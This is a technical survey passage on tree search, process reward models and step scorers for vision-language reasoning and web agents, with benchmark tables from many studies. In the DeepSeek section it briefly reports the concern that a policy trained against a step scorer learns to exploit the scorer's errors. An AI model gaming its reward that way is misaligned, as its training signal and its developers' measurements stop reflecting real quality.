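For questions with images and a definite answer, guided search seems to be at best slightly better than choosing among finished solutions at similar compute, as in text-only mathematics. Three of the studies tested the same policy, Qwen2-VL-7B, on the same 1,000 MathVista questions.

| Search | Best sampling method in the study | Search accuracy | Search budget |
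|---|---|---|---|
| PRM-BAS | 67.4% (best-of-8) | 67.2% | about equal |
| AR-MCTS | 62.3% (ORM) | 64.1% | adds retrieval |
| VReST | 62.3% (majority vote) | 65.4% | about seven times the time |

The search had no advantage in the one study that matched token counts. Best-of-8 with the PRM from Hu and colleagues also scored higher than either of the other two searches, which suggests that a good scorer matters more than the search algorithm. Comparisons between rows are rough because the studies used different prompts and the PRM's training data may resemble the test questions more closely.

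In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) studied nine ways to use extra compute and found that models take in the image's information early in the chain, after which the reasoning depends mostly on text. This may explain the similarity to text, because once the policy has described the picture, a search faces much the same task as in a word problem. If the description is wrong, choosing carefully among later steps is unlikely to help.

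The studies differ on which models gain most from extra compute. Sammani and colleagues found the largest gains, up to about 30%, in small models that already performed well. In Ong and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained about twice as much as the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) covers best-of-N, majority voting, self-refinement and beam search, and concludes that the best method depends on both the model and the task.

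Most of these policies are also weak by current standards. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored 86.8% on MathVista without an external search, well above the best result from any search or scorer described here. A stronger policy misreads fewer images, but when it does misread one, a search over text can choose only among the readings the policy proposes. Finding a better reading may require looking at the image again, for instance by enlarging part of it.

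## Searching over actions that change the image or the environment

Some reasoning steps act on an image or an environment as well as adding text. A vision-language model can enlarge part of an image, and a model that operates a browser (a web agent) can click a link or fill in a form. These actions return information that the policy couldn't have written itself. If the policy misreads the perimeter in the earlier drawing of the rectangle, enlarging the label gives it a sharper view of the digits and another chance to read them.

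### How actions change the search

An action differs from a written step because the environment determines the resulting state, which the agent has to observe and often sees only in part. For example, a browser shows one page of an online shop, but the state also includes the shop's database, which the agent can't see.

Returning to an earlier state can also be harder on the web. A crop is nearly as easy to undo as a written step because the original image is still there, but *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already entered. Its search therefore resets the website and replays every action that led to the earlier page. Trying five actions on a page four actions from the start can take 25 actions, while a search over text would need only five new steps.

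Replay works on test copies of websites, but nobody can reset a real shop after placing an order. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a search that tries to detect such irreversible actions. Before a click, it treats buttons as potentially destructive and links as usually safe. After the click, it checks whether the browser sent a type of request that normally changes data on the server. If so, it discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new root of the tree. This keeps the search from returning to states that no longer exist, but it doesn't undo the action.

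### Pointing at parts of an image

*Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViGoRL, a vision-language model that ties every reasoning step to a point in the image. Each step consists of a thought, such as "the label here gives the perimeter", and the coordinates of the point it refers to.

Sarch and colleagues used MCTS to create training examples for ViGoRL. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, proposed steps that pointed to different image regions, and the search scored the final answers for correctness. It produced about 30,000 solutions from 1,500 questions. Some go straight to the correct answer, while others follow a failed branch, insert a remark such as "wait, that seems off", and continue along a successful one. ViGoRL takes the mistakes in its corrected solutions from branches that failed, whereas Mulberry's splicing can label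 a sound step as the mistake.

Smaller models learned from these solutions and then through reinforcement learning, so ViGoRL answers new questions without an external search. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SAT-2 and BLINK, two tests of spatial reasoning. The margins of error are about 1.5 points for SAT-2 and 2.3 for BLINK.

| Training | SAT-2 | BLINK |
|---|---|---|
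| None beyond the base model | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Full method | 62.9% | 48.5% |
| Full method without coordinates | 58.7% | 45.4% |
| Full method without reinforcement learning | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Single chains from the larger model instead of MCTS | 63.3% | 46.2% |

The coordinates helped on both tests. MCTS made no difference on SAT-2, which resembles the training data, and its 2.3-point gain on BLINK is about as large as the margin of error. Replacing MCTS with single chains also removes the corrected chains, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the search from that of the corrections. With the full method, the model referred to 3.5 regions per problem and backtracked about once in every two problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it referred to 1.8 regions and never backtracked.

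In these experiments, the model points to places in the image but sees only the original view. A second version can request an enlarged crop around any point it names. Sarch and colleagues added the crops after the search, by converting its solutions into dialogues in which each request returns a crop. During reinforcement learning, they also rewarded the model for looking in different places. On V\*Bench, which asks about small details in 191 large images, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 79.1% without crops and 81.2% with them, a difference of four questions. Without the reward for looking in different places, it scored 78.0%. The 7-billion-parameter version with crops scored 86.4%, compared with 78.0% for its base model.

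### Scoring steps that contain images

Researchers call this style of reasoning "thinking with images". The PRMs for written reasoning about pictures in the previous section score text, while here a scorer must also judge whether the policy cropped the right region. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *What, Whether and How?*, examined 7,558 solutions by four such models, including two versions of ViGoRL, and found seven types of error:

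- failing to find an object in the image
- finding the object but misjudging a property, such as its color
- misjudging a relationship, such as which object is on the left
- misunderstanding the question
- giving a correct answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning
- using a tool incorrectly, for example by cropping the wrong place
- adding steps after the answer is already settled

To test guided search, Zhou and colleagues had each of four policies propose eight candidates per step, for up to ten steps, and kept the highest-scoring one each time. No PRM for this kind of reasoning existed, so they prompted three general vision-language models to score the candidates. Accuracy rose by 1–8% for three of the policies and barely changed for the fourth, PixelReasoner. They compared these results with the same policy without a scorer, not with a majority vote over eight solutions.

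Five annotators then marked the steps of 1,206 solutions. The table shows how well some of the tested models judged those steps. The first three are the models that guided the search.

| Scorer | Steps judged correctly | F1 | Tool errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 48.7% | 43.0 | 47.2% |
| Ovis2-34B | 41.7% | 45.7 | 57.5% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 21.1% | 24.3 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 41.3 | 4.6% |
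| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.8% | 43.6 | 38.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.4% | 2.6 | 0.2% |
| People | 81.2% | 80.1 | 82.3% |

About 53% of the steps are correct, so a scorer that marked every step correct would be more accurate than most of these models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B nearly does mark every step correct, which is why its F1 is so low. Most scorers were also less accurate on steps that bring in new visual information by extracting part of an image than on written steps.

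Zhou and colleagues also report that the scorers tend to approve too often. In a separate analysis, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on 78.9% of correct samples and 38.8% of incorrect ones. Both figures are higher than its overall accuracy in the table, so the two analyses must have used different counting methods.

### Best-first search on websites

Koh and colleagues ran one of the first tree searches on realistic websites, using GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as policies. Before committing to a course of action, the agent tries up to five actions from each page, searches as far as five actions ahead and expands at most 20 pages. It then moves to the best page it has found.

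To score a page, GPT-4o judges from the task and the screenshots so far whether the agent has succeeded (1), is on the way to success (0.5) or has failed (0). The page's score is the average of 20 such judgments. A new page has its parent's score until the search returns to it, because scoring every new page immediately would require more replays.

| Policy and benchmark | Without search | With search | Relative gain |
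|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, VisualWebArena | 18.9% | 26.4% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, VisualWebArena | 7.6% | 16.7% | 119.7% |
| GPT-4o, WebArena | 15.0% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, WebArena | 7.6% | 10.1% | 32.3% |

The relative gains look large partly because the starting success rates are low. Search added 2.5 to 9.1 percentage points. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o gained most on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where success rose from 12.7% to 22.2%.

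On a subset of 200 tasks, success rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with five expansions and 37.0% with 20. Koh and colleagues also had the policy complete several runs and used the same scorer to pick the best. This method reached 30% with seven runs and then leveled off. Five expansions take about as much model compute as five runs, so search did better at equal compute, but only by a few tasks. The compute comparison excludes the time spent resetting and replaying pages.

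This result is more favorable to search than most results in mathematics. One likely reason is that the scorer judges pages the agent has actually reached, so a wrong click can become obvious immediately.

### Learning from unexpected results

Observed outcomes can also improve later attempts. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, added reflection to MCTS for web agents. Their method looks for actions where the first estimate of the new page's value differs most from the average value the search later finds:

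error = | *V*(new page) − *Q*(old page, action) |

If a page first scores 0.8 but the search below it returns an average of 0.2, the error is 0.6. For the largest errors, the policy model predicts what page the action should have produced, compares it with the real page and writes a lesson. When the agent later encounters a similar task and page, the system retrieves that lesson and adds it to the prompt. Unlike the warnings in PRISM-MCTS, these lessons don't depend on a PRM's scores.

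The table shows GPT-4o's success rates on the three VisualWebArena sites. In the last version, two models generate arguments about whether a page is promising, one for and one against, before a third model scores it.

| Method | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | Relative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.6% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 1.0 |
| Best-first search from Koh and colleagues | 33.8% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 4.2–5.4 |
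| MCTS | 37.6% | 23.8% | 29.4% | 7.2–9.5 |
| MCTS with reflection | 40.2% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 7.3–7.6 |
| MCTS with reflection and debate | 41.0% | 28.7% | 32.3% | 7.4–10.1 |

Reflection added an average of 2.2 points to MCTS without consistently using more tokens. In the full system, removing reflection on actions lowered success over all 910 tasks from 33.7% to 30.2%, while removing reflection on value estimates lowered it only to 32.9%. Yu and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from GPT-4o misreading the page. For example, it mistook the cheapest product on the current page for the cheapest on the whole site.

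### Scoring actions before taking them

An agent on a live website often can't undo an action, so it has to judge its options in advance. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill for agents that call software tools. Each of its 984 examples gives the history, a correct action and a plausible wrong one, and the scorer must choose between the two actions. In one example, the agent has to copy files into a folder, but the copying tool works only within the current folder. The wrong action copies the files directly, and the correct one changes folders first.

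GPT-5, Claude-4.5-haiku and Gemini-2.5-flash chose correctly 73–75% of the time. Four PRMs trained for mathematics or web browsing scored 49–53%, about the same as guessing. A 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on tool use scored 78.6%, though it was helped by training on other examples from two of the four source benchmarks. It also scored 84.7% on GTA, a source benchmark it had not trained on.

The file-copying example comes from BFCL, a source on which all three commercial models scored below 50%. GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku had helped verify the labels, so their low scores cast some doubt on this part of the test.

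Li and colleagues then used several scorers to guide best-of-8 on GTA and BFCL. Scorers that did well on the test brought larger gains, while those with accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse. The relation was much closer than the one Song and colleagues found between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy in mathematics.

*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) trains a PRM for web agents to compare two actions on the same page. Rollout labels are impractical because live pages can't be copied or reset, so the training data pairs each correct action from a successful demonstration with a plausible but wrong one, such as the link to the 1984 film *Dune* when the task asks for the 2021 version. In a check of 100 pairs, 12 of the actions labeled wrong were actually valid.

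The agent proposes five actions at each step, and the PRM picks one through a knockout tournament. With GPT-4o as the policy, average success on the five sites of WebArena-Lite was 46.1%, compared with 31.9% without guidance and 40.7% with the earlier PRM from *Web-Shepherd* (2025). Those two baselines come from another paper, so a fairer comparison is with a PRM of the same size that Peng and colleagues trained on earlier data, which reached 38.2%. On GitLab, a site for managing code, guidance lowered success from 56.3% to 41.2%, probably because the training demonstrations came mostly from consumer websites.

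**Predicted pages.** *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives the scorer a description of the page each action would lead to, written by a separate model. In training, that model is rewarded when a judge can use its description to tell the real next page from one produced by a different action. The judge chose correctly 80.8% of the time with this model's descriptions and 49.4% with GPT-4o's. Using the same software setup throughout, GPT-4o completed 13.9% of WebArena-Lite tasks when it proposed one action per step, 21.8% when it ranked five candidate actions, and 28.5% when it ranked five with predicted pages.

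The two papers report 31.9% and 13.9% for unguided GPT-4o on the same benchmark. This difference is larger than either paper's gain from guidance, so results from different setups are weak evidence of which scorer is better.

Predicting more than one action ahead may add little. *WebWorld* (2026) found that MCTS over simulated pages brought only marginal improvements, and concluded that such simulators are more valuable for producing training data.

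### What real feedback settles

The observation after an action can show whether a page opened, a tool returned an error or a test passed, which a learned score cannot guarantee. In some environments, the observation also measures progress. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) replaces the PRM with a simple formula wherever progress is directly visible.

To measure the effect of a reliable success check, Koh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's page scores with the benchmark's own check. Success on the 200 tasks rose from 37.0% to 43.5%. The check returns 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so it couldn't help the search choose between unfinished paths. On the other 56.5% of tasks, the search never reached a page that passed the check. Judging finished tasks more accurately couldn't have solved those, but a better policy, a larger search or a scorer that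 recognizes partial progress might have.

More exploration can make results worse when the score is only a heuristic. In *Look Ahead* (2026), a beam search of width four raised the success of embodied agents (agents that control a body, such as a robot's) from 0% to 18% and increased running time from 2 to 47 seconds. Doubling the width to eight lowered success to 10% and increased the time to 87 seconds.

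Current web agents are much stronger than the GPT-4o policies in these experiments. On a different set of tasks, *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports 62.3% success for the two best agents, which use GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Policies this strong probably make fewer mistakes for a step scorer to catch.

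## Using search to train models instead of to answer questions

A system can also search in advance for solutions to training problems and train the policy on the good ones, so that the policy learns to find such solutions in a single attempt. Mulberry and ViGoRL both got training examples from searches like this.

The training problems come with correct answers, so a program can check the final answer of each path. Developers also run the search only once. Suppose the search uses as much compute as generating 100 ordinary solutions for each of 160,000 training problems, or 16 million solutions in total. Best-of-8 generates seven extra solutions for every question it answers. If both methods raised accuracy equally, searching in advance would use less compute after about 2.3 million questions, not counting the training itself.

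But scoring errors last longer when search is used for training. Wei and colleagues point out that a reward in a search affects only the problem at hand, while a reward in training changes the model. If a PRM overrates a faulty step and the policy trains on it, the policy may repeat the fault in many later answers.

Many of these systems also search when they answer questions, so their headline results combine the effect of training with the effect of that search. Separating the two requires also testing the trained model without search.

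### Training the policy and the scorer in turn

A common way to improve a policy with its own output is to sample many solutions to each problem and train on those with the right answer. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, point out that some of these solutions reach the right answer by luck, through wrong or useless steps. Their method, ReST-MCTS\*, uses a PRM to steer the search toward better steps and retrains the PRM along with the policy. Each round works as follows:

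1. The policy searches for solutions to the training problems with MCTS, guided by the current PRM.
2. The system discards unfinished paths and those with a wrong answer.
3. The policy trains on the remaining solutions.
4. The PRM trains on new step values from the search trees.

The next round starts with both updated models. The values in the last phase are not success rates. They start at 0 and reach 1 at a correct answer. Step *k* changes the value *v* by

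± (1 − *v*ₖ₋₁) / (*m*ₖ + 1)

where *m*ₖ is the number of steps still needed. The sign is positive if some path through the step reaches a correct answer and negative otherwise, and the value can't fall below 0. Along a correct four-step solution, the values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so they measure how much of the work is done. If the third step is wrong, three steps have been attempted but two are still needed, and the value falls from 0.5 to about 0.33.

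This only partly solves the problem of lucky solutions. The method still selects training solutions by their final answers, and its step values have the same weakness as hard rollout labels. Any improvement in step quality has to come from the PRM's guidance during the search.

With the same search budget, ReST-MCTS\* was more accurate than best-of-N and majority voting on MATH and on SciBench, a set of science problems. Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with three language models. All three kept improving over several rounds and did better than when trained with ReST-EM, which samples whole solutions without search.

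In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop for four rounds with small models and produced millions of solutions to 747,000 problems. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, explains that each step consists of an explanation and Python code, which the system runs as a check. In the rectangle problem, code that divides 36 by 6 would expose the mistake in "*w* = 9", but it couldn't show whether 6*w* = 36 was the right equation. The scorer is a process preference model, which learns which steps are better rather than an exact score for each.

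The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 58.8% on MATH. The trained policy, using MCTS with the trained scorer, reached 90.0%, and the system solved an average of 8 out of 15 AIME problems. The 31-point gain therefore reflects both the training and the extra compute at answer time. Other training can also improve the original model substantially. In tests by Cinquin and colleagues, the Qwen team's own instruction-tuned version reached 87.0% on MATH with a majority vote over eight samples.

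### EduFlow: searched solutions to school science questions

*EduFlow* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of training separately from the effect of extra samples. Its system answers school questions with images in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and geography. The system's search method, EduMCTS, builds solutions from six types of step.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Caption | The sides are marked *w* and 2*w*, and the perimeter is 36. |
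| Summary | The task is to find the area. |
| Sub-task | Find the width, then multiply it by the length. |
| Thinking | 6*w* = 36, so *w* = 6. The area is 6 × 12 = 72. |
| Self-reflection | 6 + 12 + 6 + 12 = 36, which matches the drawing. |
| Answer | 72 |

The scorer, EduPRM, gives each step a score, a label and a short explanation. The label is either "correct" or one of eight kinds of error:

- misreading the image
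- misunderstanding the question
- lacking the necessary knowledge
- misapplying knowledge
- reasoning illogically
- inventing facts
- calculating incorrectly
- writing something that doesn't belong in that type of step

If the policy reads the perimeter as 30, EduPRM should label the caption as a misreading and explain that the drawing gives 36.

EduPRM was trained on 420,000 examples. EduMCTS supplied 150,000 solutions, and GPT-4o made another 150,000 by inserting errors into reference answers. For the remaining 120,000, smaller models answered questions and Qwen2.5-VL-72B graded their answers.

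During the search, several models propose next steps, and EduPRM removes those with low scores. The search then uses an upper confidence bound to pick one of the remaining steps, much as Mulberry's does. Zhu and colleagues kept a finished solution only if every step was labeled "correct", which left 160,000 solutions for training. A solution that made a mistake and later fixed it would fail this filter, so the self-reflection steps in the data should mostly confirm correct work and teach little about fixing mistakes.

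The main test was K12Vista, a benchmark from the same team. The table shows the average of two scores, one for direct answers and one for step-by-step solutions.

| Model | Original | After training | With best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.0 | 31.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24.2 | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.5 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

EduFlow uses tree search only to make training data. To answer a question, the trained model writes eight complete solutions and EduPRM picks one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain, and choosing among eight solutions accounts for the rest.

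Training mostly improved the step-by-step score, which rose from 27.2 to 39.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the direct score rose from 39.8 to 44.0. Part of the step-by-step gain may come from learning to lay out solutions in a form that suits step-by-step marking. On three other benchmarks, the same model's average rose from 26.9 to 30.5.

The scorer's quality made a large difference. In the next table, each row adds one change to the row above. The scores are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on the resulting solutions.

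| Source of the training solutions | Direct | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| MCTS with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judge | 36.1 | 25.6 |
| Selected problems | 39.0 | 28.4 |
| The six step types | 40.1 | 32.2 |
| EduPRM as judge | 42.0 | 37.7 |
| Four rollouts instead of one | 44.0 | 39.5 |

Training the model on solutions from a search with a weak judge made it perform worse than it did without that training. EduPRM raised the search's success rate from 73.3% to 87.1%.

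EduPRM was also useful for choosing answers. With eight samples from the trained model, it reached a step-by-step score of 43.3, compared with 40.6 for majority voting. Going from 8 to 12 samples added only 0.2 points.

These results don't show that the training data had to come from a tree search. Zhu and colleagues also trained on a million ordinary chains of thought, which lowered the 7B model's step-by-step score to 22.2, but those chains hadn't gone through the same filter. A closer comparison would sample complete solutions from the same models, keep those in which every step passes EduPRM's filter, and train on them.

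### Search results as rewards

EduFlow trains its policy only on good solutions. Reinforcement learning can also use the bad ones. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, the policy writes a group of solutions to one problem and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push, called the advantage, is

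(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in a solution shares this advantage, so a good step in a failed solution becomes less likely too. *PROPA* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO to single steps instead. It runs MCTS on each training problem and samples a group of four next steps from a prefix. Each step's reward is the share of rollouts through it that reach the correct answer. With success rates of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the advantages would be about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Before computing advantages, PROPA also rescales the rates to widen the differences between low ones, and it skips groups whose rates are all similar.

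If the search finds no correct path for a problem, there is nothing to reward, so the policy trains on a worked solution that GPT-4.1 wrote with access to the correct answer. After the last round, Jiang and colleagues train a PRM on the search values and use it to guide MCTS on new questions.

In the reported results, PROPA beats ordinary GRPO by about 4.4 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over seven test sets, but PROPA uses a tree search at answer time while the baseline gets only one attempt. A separate test of different search methods makes it possible to split the gain between training and search. In this table, "Spatial" is the average of three test sets with questions about what changed between two pictures of a scene.

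| Method | GeoMath | Geometry3K | Spatial | MathVision | DynaMath | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, one solution | 53.2% | 54.8% | 50.4% | 30.3% | 43.4% | 47.5% |
| PROPA, one solution | 52.3% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 35.5% | 39.7% | 50.1% |
| PROPA, greedy selection | 55.7% | 52.5% | 55.8% | 44.1% | 42.1% | 51.7% |
| PROPA, MCTS with its PRM | 56.1% | 57.4% | 53.8% | 44.7% | 43.6% | 51.9% |
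| PROPA, MCTS with GPT-4.1 as scorer | 49.4% | 51.3% | 50.7% | 36.8% | 38.8% | 46.9% |

Training on search values accounts for 2.5 points of the lead, and searching at answer time accounts for 1.8. The training gain came from the spatial sets and MathVision. On the other three sets, the PROPA model did slightly worse than the model trained with ordinary GRPO when each generated one solution.

Greedy selection, which Jiang and colleagues call "BestN search", did almost as well on average as MCTS. Their tests don't compare search with majority voting or with choosing among complete solutions, so they don't show whether search was the best use of the extra compute. With GPT-4.1 as the scorer, MCTS did worse than a single solution on six of the seven sets.

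Jiang and colleagues also trained models to imitate the best path from each tree, without using the values as rewards. This lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 55.0% to 45.2% on GeoMath and from 54.4% to 35.8% on Geometry3K. The accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model fell by at most one point on these sets, so the advantage of rewards over imitation may depend on the model.

PROPA also took longer to train. On four GPUs, training Qwen2.5-VL-3B took 29 to 47 hours per task with PROPA and 8 to 16 hours with ordinary GRPO after the same kind of warm-up. Jiang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training rounds but not the same compute.

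*DeepSearch* (2025) describes another way to put MCTS inside reinforcement learning. The method decides where to search next by comparing nodes across the whole frontier of the tree, instead of always descending from the root.

### Why DeepSeek did without step scores

DeepSeek tried both PRMs and MCTS early in the development of R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) presents this history as a case study. For general reasoning, DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a policy trained against a PRM would learn to exploit the PRM's errors, and that the PRM would need repeated retraining. It dropped MCTS partly because the value model that guides the search was hard to train, which kept the policy from improving through its own searches.

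R1 instead learned from programs that checked its final answers. The developers still used trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but these scored complete responses.

*DeepSeek-R1* also explains why partial solutions are hard to value. As solutions get longer, the model more often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so it is hard to predict the end of a solution from its beginning. An experiment with a 16-billion-parameter model is consistent with this explanation. It compared GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. On MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called λ had its usual value of 0.95, but almost as well when λ was 1. At λ = 1, training relies on the actual outcome and uses the predictions only as a baseline. PPO therefore did better when it relied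 less on predictions from unfinished text, though the experiment covered only one model and one task.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests another reason to avoid step rewards: they might have kept the model from learning to correct itself. This objection applies less to scorers that give credit for repairs, such as the one by Gan and colleagues.

DeepSeek's reasons mostly concern training. Over thousands of updates, a policy in training can learn to exploit a PRM's weaknesses, while a policy that stays fixed during search can only encounter them by chance. A PRM that fails as a training reward may therefore still be useful for ranking solutions.

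### When many parts change at once

R1 became strong at mathematics without tree search, and rStar-Math did so with it. They also differ in model size, training problems, solution format and training method, so comparing their scores can't show whether search helped. A report on a whole system can show that a combination works. Guan and colleagues, for instance, showed with rStar-Math that small models can reach 90% on MATH without learning from a stronger model's solutions. To show that one part was necessary, researchers have to remove or replace it and keep the rest the same.

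For ViGoRL, Sarch and colleagues replaced MCTS with single chains from the same larger model and found little difference. *Learning from Contrasts* (2026) describes a different control, in which the main baselines all start from the same pool of MCTS solutions. Differences between them should therefore come from how each method turns the solutions into training text. This design can't measure the value of the search itself, because all these methods use its results.

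### Learning to backtrack or learning only the solution

A finished search contains wrong turns as well as a solution, and developers have to decide whether to train on both. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested this choice in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by training small models from scratch on two puzzles. One was CountDown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. The other was Sudoku with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

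A program solved the puzzles by depth-first search, which follows one path to its end, then returns to the most recent choice and tries another option. The backtracking model trained on each full search, including the dead ends. The direct model trained only on the path to the solution. On new puzzles, the backtracking model wrote one long search of up to 4,096 tokens, and the direct model wrote many short solutions in parallel. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

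At equal compute, the direct model did better on CountDown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the depth of the trees. CountDown with four numbers takes three operations, so a fresh attempt loses little work. A hard Sudoku takes dozens of entries, and starting again throws away all the correct ones. Each new token also requires more computation as the text before it grows.

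The backtracking model also copied the program's inefficient search. On CountDown, it tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program, while the direct model usually needed fewer than ten attempts for the puzzles it solved. The program solved only 57% of the CountDown training puzzles, and larger backtracking models did no better than small ones. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but not enough to overtake the direct model. Leaving out the last step of each search path made the two models perform about equally well, apparently because the backtracking model could work out that step without writing it down.

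These models had 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku, far fewer than ordinary language models. Both puzzles also have perfect checkers, which favors parallel sampling, but most written mathematics does not.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO then changed the two CountDown models differently. The backtracking model found better search strategies and solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, more than the program it had learned from and about as many as the direct model had solved before GRPO. The direct model learned to solve about 42% of puzzles on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that sampling more of them no longer helped much.
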